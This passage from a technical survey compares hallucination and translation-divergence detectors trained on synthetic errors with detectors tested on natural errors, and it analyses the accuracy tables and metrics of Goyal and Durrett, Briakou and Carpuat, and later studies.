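For comparison with their own data, Goyal and Durrett built a training set with a simplified version of the PAWS method. A program takes a sentence as the source and makes the output by randomly swapping words that have the same part of speech. It labels every arc that occurs in both sentences as supported, and every new or changed arc as unsupported. Swapping two nouns in the museum sentence gives "The renovation reopened on Monday after a two-year museum", with these labels:

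| Arc in the output | Also in the source? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| reopened → renovation (subject) | no | unsupported |
| reopened → Monday (modifier with "on") | yes | supported |
| reopened → museum (modifier with "after") | no | unsupported |
| museum → two-year (adjective) | no | unsupported |

Zhang and colleagues used a language model to discard nonsense and human raters to check the labels. Goyal and Durrett describe neither step, so their data probably contains many absurd outputs and some wrong labels. For example, swapping the nouns in "The museum and the library reopened" reverses the arc between them, so the program would label that arc unsupported even though the meaning is the same.

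A more serious limitation is that every supported arc in this data is copied from the source. The data therefore contains no correct rewordings, and a detector can get a perfect score by accepting only arcs that appear in the source.

### Accuracy on four test sets

Goyal and Durrett trained one detector on the word-swap data and another on their auto-derived data, the labelled outputs of the paraphrase model. They then added synonym pairs to the auto-derived data, followed by span-deletion and nearest-neighbour pairs. The table gives the share of held-out arcs that each detector classified correctly. The last column combines deletion and neighbour pairs, for which the paper gives no separate scores.

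| Training data | Word-swap test | Auto-derived test | Synonym test | Deletion and neighbour test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-swap | 98.5% | 71.6% | 29.6% | 80.0% |
| Auto-derived | 90.2% | 88.4% | 82.9% | 74.8% |
| Auto-derived and synonym pairs | 90.5% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 73.9% |
| Auto-derived, synonym, deletion and neighbour pairs | 92.4% | 87.8% | 96.9% | 97.6% |

The word-swap detector was almost perfect on its own kind of data, but it rejected about 70% of the arcs in valid synonym pairs. It had probably learned to do little more than look for matching arcs, which would produce errors on this scale. In the museum sentence, replacing "renovation" with "refurbishment" changes two of the four arcs, and replacing "reopened" changes three. On the auto-derived test, the detector scored slightly below the 72.7% that a program gets by always answering "supported", and close to the 74.2% from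 simple arc matching.

The auto-derived detector transferred much better, and even scored higher on word swaps than on auto-derived data. Goyal and Durrett concluded that errors introduced by rules do not cover the range of errors that generation models produce. The difference may equally come from the supported examples. Both labelling rules count an arc as supported if it also occurs in the source, so a detector trained on auto-derived data learns most of what it needs for the word-swap test. The auto-derived data also contains correct rewordings, which the word-swap data lacks.

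Adding synonym pairs raised accuracy on the synonym test by 13.1 points, and adding deletion and neighbour pairs raised accuracy on the corresponding test by 23.7 points. The deletion and neighbour pairs also raised accuracy slightly on word swaps (1.9 points) and synonyms (0.9 points). But the two additions together lowered accuracy on the paraphrase model's outputs by 0.6 points, or about 130 of 22,000 arcs.

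The additions may still have helped with paraphrases despite that small loss. The auto-derived test wrongly labels some valid synonyms as unsupported, so a detector that learned to accept them would lose points for correct answers. Only human labels could show whether this happened.

### Test sets with only one label

Every labelled arc in the synonym test is supported, and every labelled arc in the deletion and neighbour test is unsupported. A program that always answered "unsupported" would therefore score 0% on the first and 100% on the second. The word-swap detector rejects most new wording whether or not it is correct, so its score of 80.0% on deletion and neighbour pairs, compared with 74.8% for the auto-derived detector, does not show that it is better at detecting errors.

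Averaging the two scores removes the advantage of leaning towards one answer. The result is the balanced accuracy on the two test sets combined:

| Training data | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Word-swap | 54.8% |
| Auto-derived | 78.9% |
| Auto-derived and synonym pairs | 85.0% |
| Auto-derived, synonym, deletion and neighbour pairs | 97.3% |

By this measure, the word-swap detector was only a little better than guessing. The added training pairs brought real gains, because synonym pairs did not make the detector accept many more deleted spans, and deletion and neighbour pairs did not make it reject more synonyms.

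A detector could get even a balanced score of 97.3% without comparing meanings. All the labelled arcs in a pair have the same label, so a detector that recognised which recipe produced the pair could give every arc the same verdict and score well on both tests. It could recognise the recipe from surface differences. The two sentences in a synonym pair have nearly the same length and structure, whereas span deletion makes the source shorter than the output and sometimes ungrammatical. Neighbour pairs may differ in more words than synonym pairs do.

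The auto-derived test is harder to pass this way because a single output can contain both supported and unsupported arcs. Span deletion could offer the same protection if people checked and labelled the arcs that remain after the deletion instead of leaving them out.

Goyal and Durrett left the deletion and neighbour pairs out of the version they used for ranking, and they gave no reason in the paper or its appendix. The scores do not suggest one either, since the full version did better on three of the four tests and only 0.2 points worse on the other. They did not report how well the full version ranks summaries, so their 83.6% on the summary pairs of Falke and colleagues is no evidence for or against training on deleted spans or neighbours.

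### Three edits for English-French sentence pairs

Briakou and Carpuat studied semantic divergences, which are differences in meaning between a sentence and its supposed translation. They took their sentences from WikiMatrix, a collection of sentence pairs that a program had matched across the language versions of Wikipedia. In one pair, the English sentence describes the song "The Maple Leaf Forever" as Canada's unofficial anthem for a long period, while the French one calls it an English Canadian patriotic song composed by Alexander Muir.

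To make synthetic data, they chose the 5,500 pairs that LASER, a multilingual sentence encoder, rated as most similar, and set 500 of them aside for development. They treated all these pairs as equivalent in meaning and altered them in three ways. The examples come from an English sentence about someone who is asking for help:

| Edit | Original words | Altered words |
|---|---|---|
| Subtree deletion | you can see from this how weak they are | you can see from this |
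| Phrase replacement | suddenly asking your help | absolutely fighting his policy |
| Lexical substitution | asking your help | asking your mercy |

**Subtree deletion** picks a word and all the words that depend on it, then deletes either those English words or the French words aligned with them. The subtree must have more than one word and cover less than half of the sentence. Goyal and Durrett's random spans can start and end anywhere, so deleting them can leave fragments such as "reopened on two-year renovation". A subtree is a grammatical unit, such as "after a two-year renovation", so deleting it is more likely to leave a normal sentence.

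**Phrase replacement** swaps a sequence of words for another with the same parts of speech. This keeps most sentences grammatical, but the new phrase may be unrelated to the topic.

**Lexical substitution** replaces an English word with a more general or more specific one. WordNet supplies the candidates, and a BERT model picks the one that best fits the sentence. In *Detecting Fine-Grained Semantic Divergences to Improve Translation Understanding Across Languages*, Briakou (2023) gives the example of "help". WordNet offered "communication", "forgiveness" and "mercy", of which BERT predicted only "mercy" for that position.

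These pairs would need different labels to train a hallucination detector, because whether two sentences diverge doesn't depend on which one is the source. A pair with "museum" in one sentence and "building" in the other is divergent either way, but the output is supported only if "museum" is in the source. The same goes for a pair in which one sentence has lost a phrase.

### Ranking the edits by size

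An ordinary classifier learns to put every altered pair in the same class, whether the edit changed one word or half the sentence. Briakou and Carpuat instead trained a multilingual version of BERT to rank pairs by how closely their meanings match. The network gives each sentence pair a score F, and training minimises

L = (1/|D|) Σ max{0, ξ − F(x) + F(y)},

where D is the set of comparisons, x is the pair that should score higher, y is the one that should score lower, and ξ is the required margin between them. With a margin of 5, scores of 3 and 1 give a loss of 3, because the gap is only 2. Scores of 3 and −2 give no loss.

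For each original pair, the ranking method uses four comparisons:

1. The original should score higher than a version with a more general word.
2. The original should score higher than a version with a more specific word.
3. A version with a substituted word should score higher than one with a replaced phrase.
4. A version with a substituted word should score higher than one with a deleted subtree.

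The order is correct only if larger edits change the meaning more. They often will, but deleting an aside may change it less than replacing a single word. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so it does not determine which score should separate equivalent pairs from divergent ones.

### REFRESD: real differences labelled by people

For a realistic test, Briakou and Carpuat built a dataset called REFRESD from 1,039 other WikiMatrix sentence pairs. Three bilingual annotators first highlighted the words in each pair whose meaning was missing or different in the other sentence, then labelled the pair as a whole. By majority vote, 369 pairs had no difference in meaning, 418 had some difference and 252 were unrelated.

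Many of the differences resemble the synthetic ones. In one pair, both sentences report that a series edited by Stefano Piani was heavily reworked in 2004, but only the French sentence adds that sales had dropped. Subtree deletion could have produced this pair. However, these are natural differences between human-written sentences, not errors made by a language model, so the results are only indirect evidence about hallucination detection.

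Annotators agreed moderately on the sentence labels, at 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed mainly about whether a small difference counted. In one pair, only the English sentence describes a later series of Ferrari cars as "further refined", and one of the three annotators considered this a difference in meaning. The researchers removed the few pairs that some annotators had called unrelated and others equivalent, which probably made the test slightly easier.

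### Scores on synthetic and real differences

Briakou and Carpuat measured performance with a weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for equivalent and divergent pairs, weighted by the number of pairs in each class. The table compares detectors trained with the margin loss. For the synthetic scores, each detector was tested on the same kinds of altered pairs it had trained on. The other columns show scores on REFRESD.

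| Training edits | Synthetic F1 | Real F1 | Real divergences caught | Real equivalents accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical substitution | 92 | 72 | 70% | 75% |
| Phrase replacement | 93 | 80 | 82% | 76% |
| Subtree deletion | 95 | 82 | 81% | 83% |
| One random edit per original | 88 | 82 | 87% | 73% |
| All edits, each compared with the original | 90 | 81 | 94% | 59% |
| All edits, ranked by size | 79 | 84 | 91% | 72% |

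All the detectors beat LASER, which scored 53 on the real pairs with its standard threshold. Labelling every pair divergent would score about 51. LASER was at a disadvantage because it had been used to find the pairs in WikiMatrix, so the collection probably contained few that it could easily reject.

The detectors trained on a single edit scored 13 to 20 points lower on real differences than on synthetic ones. Their synthetic scores were also a poor guide to which would do best on real differences. Lexical substitution and phrase replacement were one point apart on synthetic pairs but eight points apart on real ones. Lexical substitution makes only subtle changes to single words, whereas the real divergences include added phrases and unrelated sentences.

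Training the detector to rank all the edits gave the lowest score on synthetic data and the highest on real data. Briakou and Carpuat took this as a sign that synthetic and real divergences differ. The training method may also have lowered the synthetic score, because it places single-word substitutions in the middle of the scale, where many could fall on the wrong side of the threshold. The ranked detector accepted 96% of the synthetic equivalents but caught only 63% of the synthetic divergences.

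The F1 scores overstate the advantage of combining edits. Subtree deletion alone matched or beat the two mixtures that did not rank the edits. Ranking scored two points higher than subtree deletion because it caught more divergences, though it also accepted fewer equivalents. Since 64% of the real pairs are divergent, weighted F1 favours a detector that leans toward labelling pairs divergent. Balanced accuracy is nearly the same for both detectors, at about 82% for subtree deletion and 81.5% for ranking. A threshold-free measure such as AUROC would show whether ranking improved the detector's scores or only moved its threshold, but the paper does not report one.

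The margin made little difference to this comparison. Averaged over six margins, F1 on the real pairs was 83.7 for ranking, 82.7 for subtree deletion, 80.3 for one random edit per original, and 79.5 for comparing every edit with the original.

Mixing edits is still useful when no real examples are available, because a developer cannot know in advance which edit will work best. Lexical substitution alone scored ten points lower than either subtree deletion or a random mixture, so mixing protects against a poor choice even if it does not beat the best single edit.

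How the training data pairs its examples mattered as much as the choice of edit. Briakou and Carpuat compared the margin loss with ordinary classification training on the same kinds of edits:

| Training method | Real F1, one random edit per original | Real F1, all edits |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, altered examples chosen at random | 73 | 66 |
| Classification, originals paired with their altered versions | 81 | 76 |
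| Margin loss on the same pairs | 82 | 81 |

When each original appears beside its altered version, a detector cannot tell the label from topic or general style, so it has to use what the edit changed. With all edits in the training data, the researchers suspected that the many altered examples biased the detector toward the label "divergent". The margin loss reduced this bias but did not remove it, and the detector still classified only 59% of the real equivalents as equivalent.

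### Finding the words that differ

Briakou and Carpuat also trained detectors to mark individual words. The labels came from the program that altered the sentences, which recorded the words it changed, and from a word aligner, which found the corresponding French words. The combined training method added a word-level classification loss to the ranking loss, so one network learned both tasks.

The gap between synthetic and real differences was larger here. A detector trained only to mark words had an F1 for divergent words of 88 on synthetic pairs, but between 39 and 46 on real pairs with some difference in meaning. The real score depended on how many annotators had to highlight a word for it to count as divergent. Combining the tasks and ranking the edits lowered the synthetic score to 75 and raised the real score to between 45 and 51.

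In an example from the published code, *xling SemDiv* (Briakou and Carpuat, 2020), the detector marked fewer words in an English sentence than the annotators did. The English sentence says that complaints "of this sort were so loud and frequent" that the owners of a lighthouse sent Sir John Thomson "to examine and make arrangements on the subject". The French sentence says only that complaints remained frequent and that Thomson came to remedy the problem. The annotators' labels cover most of the first quoted phrase and all of the second. The detector marked only "sort", "examine", "make", "arrangements" and "subject", so it found the second difference but did not mark "loud".

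Some of the gap comes from the human labels. The annotators highlighted words to justify their verdict on the whole sentence, and they often chose different ones. The average F1 between two annotators' highlights was only 34 for words and 46 for longer spans. A detector could therefore find a real difference and still score lower for marking different words from the annotators. The synthetic labels avoid this ambiguity and are easier to reproduce because they record exactly which words the program edited.

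### Choosing a detector without real examples

A developer who relied on Briakou and Carpuat's synthetic scores would have rejected the ranked detector, which had the highest F1 on real pairs. A high score on data from the training recipe shows little more than that the detector can recognise that recipe's output. Goyal and Durrett found the same problem with summaries in 2021. Detectors that scored over 90% on held-out synthetic data did far worse on real output.

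Testing on a different recipe is more informative and takes almost no extra work. The word-swap detector scored 98.5% on word swaps but only 29.6% on synonym pairs, a serious weakness that the word-swap test had missed. A good result, however, only covers the recipes that the developer thought to include. The test also needs both supported and unsupported examples, preferably with similar wording, so that a detector can't score well by favouring one answer or relying on the form of the pair.

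A set of real, human-labelled examples can be too small for training but still large enough to compare detectors. According to Briakou, annotating REFRESD took about 54 hours and cost $780 in payments to annotators. With 1,039 pairs, the sampling error of an accuracy near 84% is about one percentage point. That is precise enough to separate lexical substitution from subtree deletion, but not to settle a difference of one or two points. Longer texts take more work per example. *SwissGov-RSD* (Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich, 2025) has since extended human labelling of individual words to 224 documents, comparing English with German, French and Italian.

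## 2021 to 2026: comparison with the errors real systems make

Briakou and Carpuat tested their detectors on differences between sentences that people had written. In 2021, Goyal and Durrett compared synthetic errors with real errors in machine-written summaries. They sorted both into the same categories, then took detectors trained on synthetic errors and tested them on summaries that people had labelled.

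### What summarizers get wrong

They categorise errors by which part of the sentence is wrong and by whether the error is intrinsic (it misrepresents the source) or extrinsic (it adds information that is not in the source). The examples come from an article about Apple's offer to refund Australian customers who felt misled about the new iPad.

| Part of the sentence | Intrinsic error | Extrinsic error |
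|---|---|---|
| Entity | "Paul Telstra", a mixture of the lawyer Paul Anastassiou and the network operator Telstra | a name, number or date that the article does not give |
| Event | the lawyer "never claimed" something, when the article says this of Apple | Apple "held a press conference" |
| Other noun phrase | a description that belongs to a different noun in the article | an invented description |

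A fourth category covers repeated words, ungrammatical text and sentences that are wrong throughout. When two of the researchers labelled the same 50 summaries, they agreed on which spans were errors 74% of the time. When both marked a span, they agreed on its category 84% of the time.

For XSum, they examined 100 summaries by BART, then one of the best summarization models, and found that 60% of its errors were extrinsic. For CNN/DailyMail, they used summaries that Kryściński and colleagues had collected from ten systems. Only 14% of those contained an error, and most of the errors were intrinsic, typically arising when a system shortened or merged sentences. One summary described two boys as being in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there.

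Much of this contrast comes from the training data. XSum uses the first sentence of each BBC article as its summary, and that sentence often contains facts that the rest of the article lacks. A model trained on XSum therefore learns to add facts too. The CNN/DailyMail summaries were written as summaries, and they stay closer to the article.

Goyal and Durrett compared these errors with two kinds of synthetic data. The entity-centred set applies FactCC's edits to reference summaries and has about 50,000 examples for each news collection. Its errors are mostly wrong names and noun phrases, and nearly all its event errors come from swapped pronouns. The generation-centred set has 40,000 examples per collection. It uses the paraphrase model's tenth-best rewording of each reference summary and labels the new information as unsupported. Neither set matched the real summarizers' mix of errors. A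 single recipe could not have matched both collections, because their real errors differed so much.

### High synthetic scores, low real scores

The researchers trained three detectors on each set. One judges the whole summary, and another is the arc-level model, DAE. The third, DAE-Weak, also scores arcs but learns only from labels for whole summaries. If a summary is supported, all its arcs must be. If it is unsupported, at least one arc that does not occur in the article must be wrong. For an unsupported summary, training therefore maximises

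log ∏_{a∈F} pₐ + log(1 − ∏_{a∉F} pₐ),

where pₐ is the predicted probability that arc a is supported and F is the set of arcs that also occur in the article. The second term is the log of the probability that at least one new arc is wrong. If a summary has two new arcs with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, that probability is 1 − 0.18, or 0.82. For a supported summary, only the first term applies, and F contains every arc.

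The table compares scores on held-out synthetic examples with balanced accuracy on real summaries.

| Training data | Detector | CNN/DailyMail, synthetic | CNN/DailyMail, real | XSum, synthetic | XSum, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-centred | Whole summary | 96.4% | 72.3% | 96.1% | 50.9% |
| Entity-centred | DAE | 95.4% | 76.7% | 94.3% | 51.2% |
| Entity-centred | DAE-Weak | 94.8% | 75.2% | 95.3% | 53.6% |
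| Generation-centred | Whole summary | 91.2% | 64.4% | 97.9% | 54.2% |
| Generation-centred | DAE | 97.3% | 72.1% | 97.1% | 53.0% |
| Generation-centred | DAE-Weak | 97.8% | 71.1% | 95.9% | 51.6% |

On CNN/DailyMail, all six detectors did better than guessing. Training on FactCC's simple edits worked better than training on the paraphrase model's outputs, which were supposed to be more realistic. On XSum, the detectors did little better than guessing. The test had only 500 summaries, most of them unsupported, so the sampling error is probably nearly three points, and even the best score is hard to distinguish from 50%.

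The synthetic scores also did not help in deciding when to stop training. During training, accuracy on held-out synthetic examples rose steadily, while accuracy on human-labelled CNN/DailyMail summaries fluctuated widely.

Goyal and Durrett attribute the failure on XSum to the difference between synthetic and real errors. Wrong labels probably contributed too. Both recipes treat the reference summary as supported, but most of XSum's contain unsupported content. The synthetic data would therefore have trained the detectors to accept additions that count as errors in the test. The experiment does not separate the two causes, so it is unclear how much better the same edits would have worked on clean reference summaries.

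### Human labels and their limits

The researchers then trained the detectors on 2,000 XSum summaries in which annotators had highlighted the unsupported words. They counted an arc as unsupported if either of its words was highlighted. This set was 20 to 25 times smaller than the synthetic ones, but it worked much better:

| Detector | XSum, real |
|---|---|
| Whole summary | 65.6% |
| DAE-Weak | 70.9% |
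| DAE | 78.7% |

The arc-level model scored 7.8 points higher when its training labels marked where the errors were than when they covered only the whole summary. But the best detector trained on these natural errors scored 55.9% on CNN/DailyMail, about 21 points below the best detector trained on FactCC's edits. Synthetic errors from the same collection as the test data were therefore more useful here than natural errors from a different collection.

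Labels did transfer between systems that summarized the same collection. Goyal and Durrett tested DAE on each of four XSum systems after training it on 2,000 summaries from other sources, with and without 200 of the tested system's own. Leaving out the system's own summaries raised accuracy slightly in three cases and lowered it by 2.6 points in the fourth. All four systems had learned from the same reference summaries, which may have given them similar faults.

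The detector also helped improve a summarizer. The researchers used it to find unsupported words in XSum's reference summaries and ignored those words when training BART. On 50 test articles, human raters judged 46.5% of the resulting summaries to be factual on average, compared with 37.4% after ordinary training. A general method for noisy training data reached 39.1%.

### Newer summarizers

Real errors also change as systems improve. In *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) combined nine human-labelled datasets into a benchmark called AggreFact and grouped the summaries by the age of the system that wrote them. The table gives balanced accuracy on CNN/DailyMail for five of the nine detectors they tested. QuestEval and QAFactEval, like QAGS, rely on question answering. SummaC-Conv compares sentences, and ChatGPT is prompted for a verdict.

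| Detector | Systems before Transformers | Early Transformers | BART, PEGASUS and T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 69.7% | 67.9% | 59.4% |
| QuestEval | 65.2% | 64.3% | 63.7% |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9% | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| QAFactEval | 80.3% | 69.1% | 61.6% |
| ChatGPT | 74.3% | 64.5% | 66.2% |

The average for all nine detectors fell from 72.6% on the oldest systems to 59.8% on the newest. Tang and colleagues suggest that older systems made more obvious mistakes, such as repetition. Since the oldest systems produced about 70% of the CNN/DailyMail test summaries, a single average over the whole benchmark would largely hide the decline. There was no consistent decline on XSum. DAE, which was trained on human-labelled XSum summaries, ranked first on the newest systems' XSum summaries, at 73.1%, but sixth on their CNN/DailyMail summaries.

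The benchmark also shows how much the measured mix of errors depends on the annotators. Two of the datasets label the same XSum summaries but report very different proportions of each error type, and their annotators gave opposite verdicts on 98 summaries. BART's XSum summaries also appear to have more intrinsic errors in Goyal and Durrett's annotations than in another group's. When all the annotations are combined, extrinsic errors make up about 70% of errors on XSum and about half on CNN/DailyMail, a smaller difference than the 2021 study suggested. A developer who copies the proportions from one annotated sample could therefore reproduce the annotators' habits as well as the system's errors.

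### Natural, semi-natural and synthetic errors

"Real" and "synthetic" leave out a useful middle case. Belikova and Rykov divide benchmarks into three groups according to how the errors got there:

- **Natural:** a system makes the errors while doing its intended task, as in *RAGTruth*.
- **Semi-natural:** a system makes the errors itself, but under conditions chosen to provoke them. PsiloQA withholds the text needed to answer a question, and HaluEval-Wild selects real users' queries that are likely to cause trouble.
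- **Synthetic:** a rule or a model creates the errors directly. HADES alters existing text, and FAVA-Bench inserts factual errors of chosen types.

Semi-natural data contains more errors than natural data, but it overrepresents the kinds of error that the chosen conditions provoke. Belikova and Rykov warn that performance on synthetic data may not carry over to natural errors.

Some training sets are hard to classify as synthetic or real. The generation-centred summaries contain mistakes that a model actually made, but it was paraphrasing rather than summarizing, and the researchers deliberately chose its tenth-best attempt. The comparison is clearer in machine translation, where different groups trained detectors on synthetic or semi-natural errors and tested both kinds of detector on translations of unaltered text.

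### Detached translations

Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, studied translations that bear little or no relation to their source. In one case, a German sentence about moving into a room and enjoying the view was translated as "The staff were very friendly and helpful." They do not count a mistranslated name as a hallucination, so their definition is much narrower than the one used for summaries.

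Professional translators labelled 3,415 suspicious translations, selected with ten detection methods from about 1.3 million translations of clean text. They found 294 hallucinations and 1,073 lesser errors, and judged the remaining 2,048 translations correct.

One of the ten methods was a detector trained on synthetic errors. Its developers had replaced words in good translations and trained a language model to find the replacements. It was among the worst at finding natural hallucinations, and most of the translations it flagged were correct. Guerreiro and colleagues point out that its training data probably contained no severely wrong translations and that it might flag synonyms as errors. The detector was designed to find single wrong words, so the test put it at a disadvantage.

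The best method that did not need a human reference translation was the translation model's own average log-probability,

(1/L) Σₖ log P(yₖ | y₁, …, yₖ₋₁, x),

where x is the source and y₁ to y_L are the output's word pieces. A low value means that the model was unsure of its output. This score requires no examples of errors at all.

It still raises many false alarms. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, used the same translations and set each detector's threshold to catch 90% of the hallucinations. By their count, 9.5% of the translations were hallucinations, so flagging every translation would give 9.5% precision.

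| Method | Precision, all hallucinations | Precision, fully detached only |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 13.9% | 31.0% |
| Source's share of influence on the output | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| Entailment in both directions | 24.1% | 60.4% |
| Similarity of sentence embeddings (LaBSE) | 25.9% | 70.3% |

The entailment method multiplies the probability that the source implies the translation by the probability that the translation implies the source. Its classifier was trained on ordinary entailment data in 15 languages, with no translation errors, yet its precision on all hallucinations was well above that of log-probability. For errors this severe, training a detector to compare meanings in general may help more than training it on examples of the errors.

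### Provoking a translation model's own errors

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, trained a detector on semi-natural errors. They provoked these in three steps:

1. A program slightly damages a source sentence by misspelling words, capitalising them or inserting a random word at the start.
2. The translation model translates both the original and the damaged version.
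3. The program keeps the pair if the first translation is reasonably good and the second has almost nothing in common with it. It measures both with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for shared word sequences. The first translation must score above 0.3 against a human reference, and the second must score below 0.03 against the first.

In their English-Chinese analysis, 50,000 source sentences yielded 2,200 such pairs. The researchers then traced how much each source word contributed to each output word, using a technique called layerwise relevance propagation (LRP). When the model hallucinated, it relied on a few source words, and their contributions hardly changed from one output word to the next. To measure this, the researchers divided the output into blocks of k words, averaged the contributions within each block to get a vector R̄ⱼ, and computed

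sₖ = average over j of cos(R̄ⱼ, R̄ⱼ₊₁).

A value near 1 means that the model kept using the same source words throughout.

A classifier with fewer than 400 parameters learned to detect hallucinations from these measurements, using about 1,000 training examples per language pair. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual encoder, on about 300,000 constructed pairs. They created unsupported translations in several ways, including pairing a source with a random translation, repeating a phrase many times and deleting a clause from the source, which is a form of span deletion.

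The detectors were tested on 423 German-English and 408 English-Chinese translations of unaltered text, of which 189 and 111, respectively, were hallucinations. The scores are AUROC.

| Detector | Training errors | German-English | English-Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP classifier | provoked in the translation model | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| Attention classifier | provoked in the translation model | 0.701 | 0.686 |
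| XLM-R | constructed from text | 0.456 | 0.933 |

The LRP classifier was trained on provoked errors but also worked well on natural ones. Its training examples were not the only reason, because the attention classifier learned from the same errors and did much worse. That classifier estimated each source word's contribution from the model's attention weights. XLM-R, which was trained on constructed errors, came close to the LRP classifier on English-Chinese but did very badly on the German test sentences. Those sentences came from European Union law, which differs more from the training texts than the talks used for Chinese do, and Xu and colleagues attribute XLM-R's poor result to this change of subject. They did not train XLM-R on the provoked errors, so it is unclear how much of its weakness came from the constructed data.

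A further test used 10,000 English news sentences, where hallucinations were rare. For both the LRP classifier and XLM-R, 45% of the 20 translations ranked most suspicious were hallucinations. On text similar to its training data, the detector trained on constructed errors was thus just as good at the top of its ranking. When each detector was set to flag 1% of the translations, counting only those flagged by both raised precision to 83%, but there were only 12 such translations.

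### Errors a model makes and errors it reads

Another kind of detector, called a probe, is a small classifier that takes the language model's internal vectors as input and predicts whether the model's output is supported. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, trained probes on both synthetic errors and natural ones, which they call "organic".

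The natural errors came from Llama-2-13B, a language model that summarized news articles, answered in a conversation using a given fact, and described restaurants from a list of attributes. Human annotators marked the unsupported words. The synthetic errors were different for each task:

- **Summaries:** people edited reference summaries to make them wrong.
- **Conversation:** ChatGPT changed the given fact so that it no longer supported the original reply, and the researchers corrected failed attempts.
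- **Restaurants:** a program removed or replaced some of the listed attributes and left the description alone. Removing an attribute is the equivalent of span deletion for a list.

The table gives the F1 for detecting outputs with at least one error. The last column is for a random guesser whose alarm rate was tuned to maximize F1.

| Task | Natural to natural | Synthetic to natural | Natural to synthetic | Synthetic to synthetic | Tuned guesser on natural |
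|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| Conversation | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Restaurants | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.72 |

Probes trained on synthetic errors detected other synthetic errors very well, but on natural errors they scored below the tuned guesser in two of the three tasks. The conversation and restaurant results fit the pattern found in summarization. News summaries are an exception, where the synthetic training set gave a slightly better result than the natural one despite being smaller. Neither result was close to the human score of 0.71.

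The comparison with the guesser makes the synthetic data look worse than it was. In the conversation task, 64% of natural replies contained errors, so flagging every reply gives an F1 of about 0.78. Flagging half of them at random would give about 0.56, and the probe trained on synthetic data scored 0.65. The probe had probably learned something about natural errors but flagged too few replies given how common errors were. The paper does not report AUROC, which would separate the probe's ability to distinguish errors from how often it flagged replies.

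Researchers use forced decoding to get the internal vectors for a synthetic error. They feed the model the prompt and the finished text and record its vectors at each word, without having it generate any words. The calculation is the same as during generation, because each vector depends only on the prompt and the words so far. The difference is how well the text fits the model's own predictions.

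Suppose that, according to the source, the museum reopened on Monday. If a model writes "Tuesday" itself, its vectors just before that word must have given "Tuesday" a reasonable probability. If a researcher inserts "Tuesday", the model may have strongly predicted "Monday", and the vectors that follow may reflect the mismatch. A probe trained on inserted errors could learn to detect this mismatch, which is weaker or absent in the model's own errors. CH-Wang and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of error produce different internal signals, but they do not test this explanation.

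One of their results counts against a simple version of this idea. They also ran the 13-billion-parameter model's outputs through Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B, then trained probes on the resulting vectors. The F1 was almost identical for all three sizes, although the smaller and larger models had generated none of the text. Errors evidently remain detectable in another model's vectors, at least within one family of similarly trained models. The kind of text may therefore matter more than which model produced it.

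Forced text has also given a misleading picture in translation research. When earlier researchers made a translation model continue from random opening words, the source had less influence on the output. Xu and colleagues found that the source had slightly more influence than normal when the model produced hallucinations itself. But Dale and colleagues measured influence differently and found that low source influence was one of the best signs of fully detached natural hallucinations. The disagreement may come from the measures or from the damaged inputs Xu and colleagues used.

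### Genuine errors in peer reviews

The most encouraging recent result for synthetic training data comes from *HalluPeer*, the 2026 study in which experts found 20 hallucinations in 1,161 real peer reviews. A language model created the training errors by rewriting sentences in human-written reviews to include particular kinds of mistake, such as a wrong number or a misattributed result. The researchers fine-tuned detectors on altered reviews from one machine-learning conference, ICLR, and tested them on unaltered reviews from another, NeurIPS.

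| Detector | Hallucinated reviews found (of 20) | False alarms (of 1,141) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 20 | 252 | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted only | 19 | 337 | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 16 | 264 | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted only | 14 | 388 | 3.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted only | 17 | 3 | 85.0% |

Fine-tuning on synthetic errors helped both Qwen models find more real errors and raise fewer false alarms, so the gain did not come merely from flagging more often. The larger model found every error and wrongly flagged 22.1% of the clean reviews. However, the test contained only 20 errors, and a detector that misses one error in ten on average would still find all 20 about 12% of the time.

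The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B flagged 272 reviews, and 252 of them were clean. It could still save work as a first filter, because an editor would have to check 272 reviews instead of 1,161. The researchers separately checked 200 passages that the detector had flagged and confirmed only 11 as hallucinations. Some false alarms arose when a reviewer repeated an exaggerated claim from the paper under review. Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose model without this training, missed three errors but flagged only 20 reviews.

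### Why precision falls when errors are rare

On synthetic NeurIPS reviews, half of them altered, the same fine-tuned Qwen3-32B had a precision of 87% and a recall of 85%. Most of the drop to 7.4% follows from the rarity of real errors. If π is the share of reviews with an error, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

With π = 0.5 and r = 0.85, a precision of 87% implies that f is about 12.7%. Now suppose that the detector keeps exactly the same recall and false-positive rate on the 1,161 real reviews:

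| | Half the reviews altered | 20 errors in 1,161 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews with an error | 580 | 20 |
| Correct alarms (85%) | 493 | 17 |
| Clean reviews | 581 | 1,141 |
| False alarms (12.7%) | 74 | 145 |
| Precision | 87% | 10.5% |

Precision would fall to 10.5% even if real and synthetic reviews were equally easy to judge. It fell further, to 7.4%, because the detector wrongly flagged 22.1% of the clean real reviews, compared with 12.7% of the clean synthetic ones, although it also caught more of the errors in real reviews.

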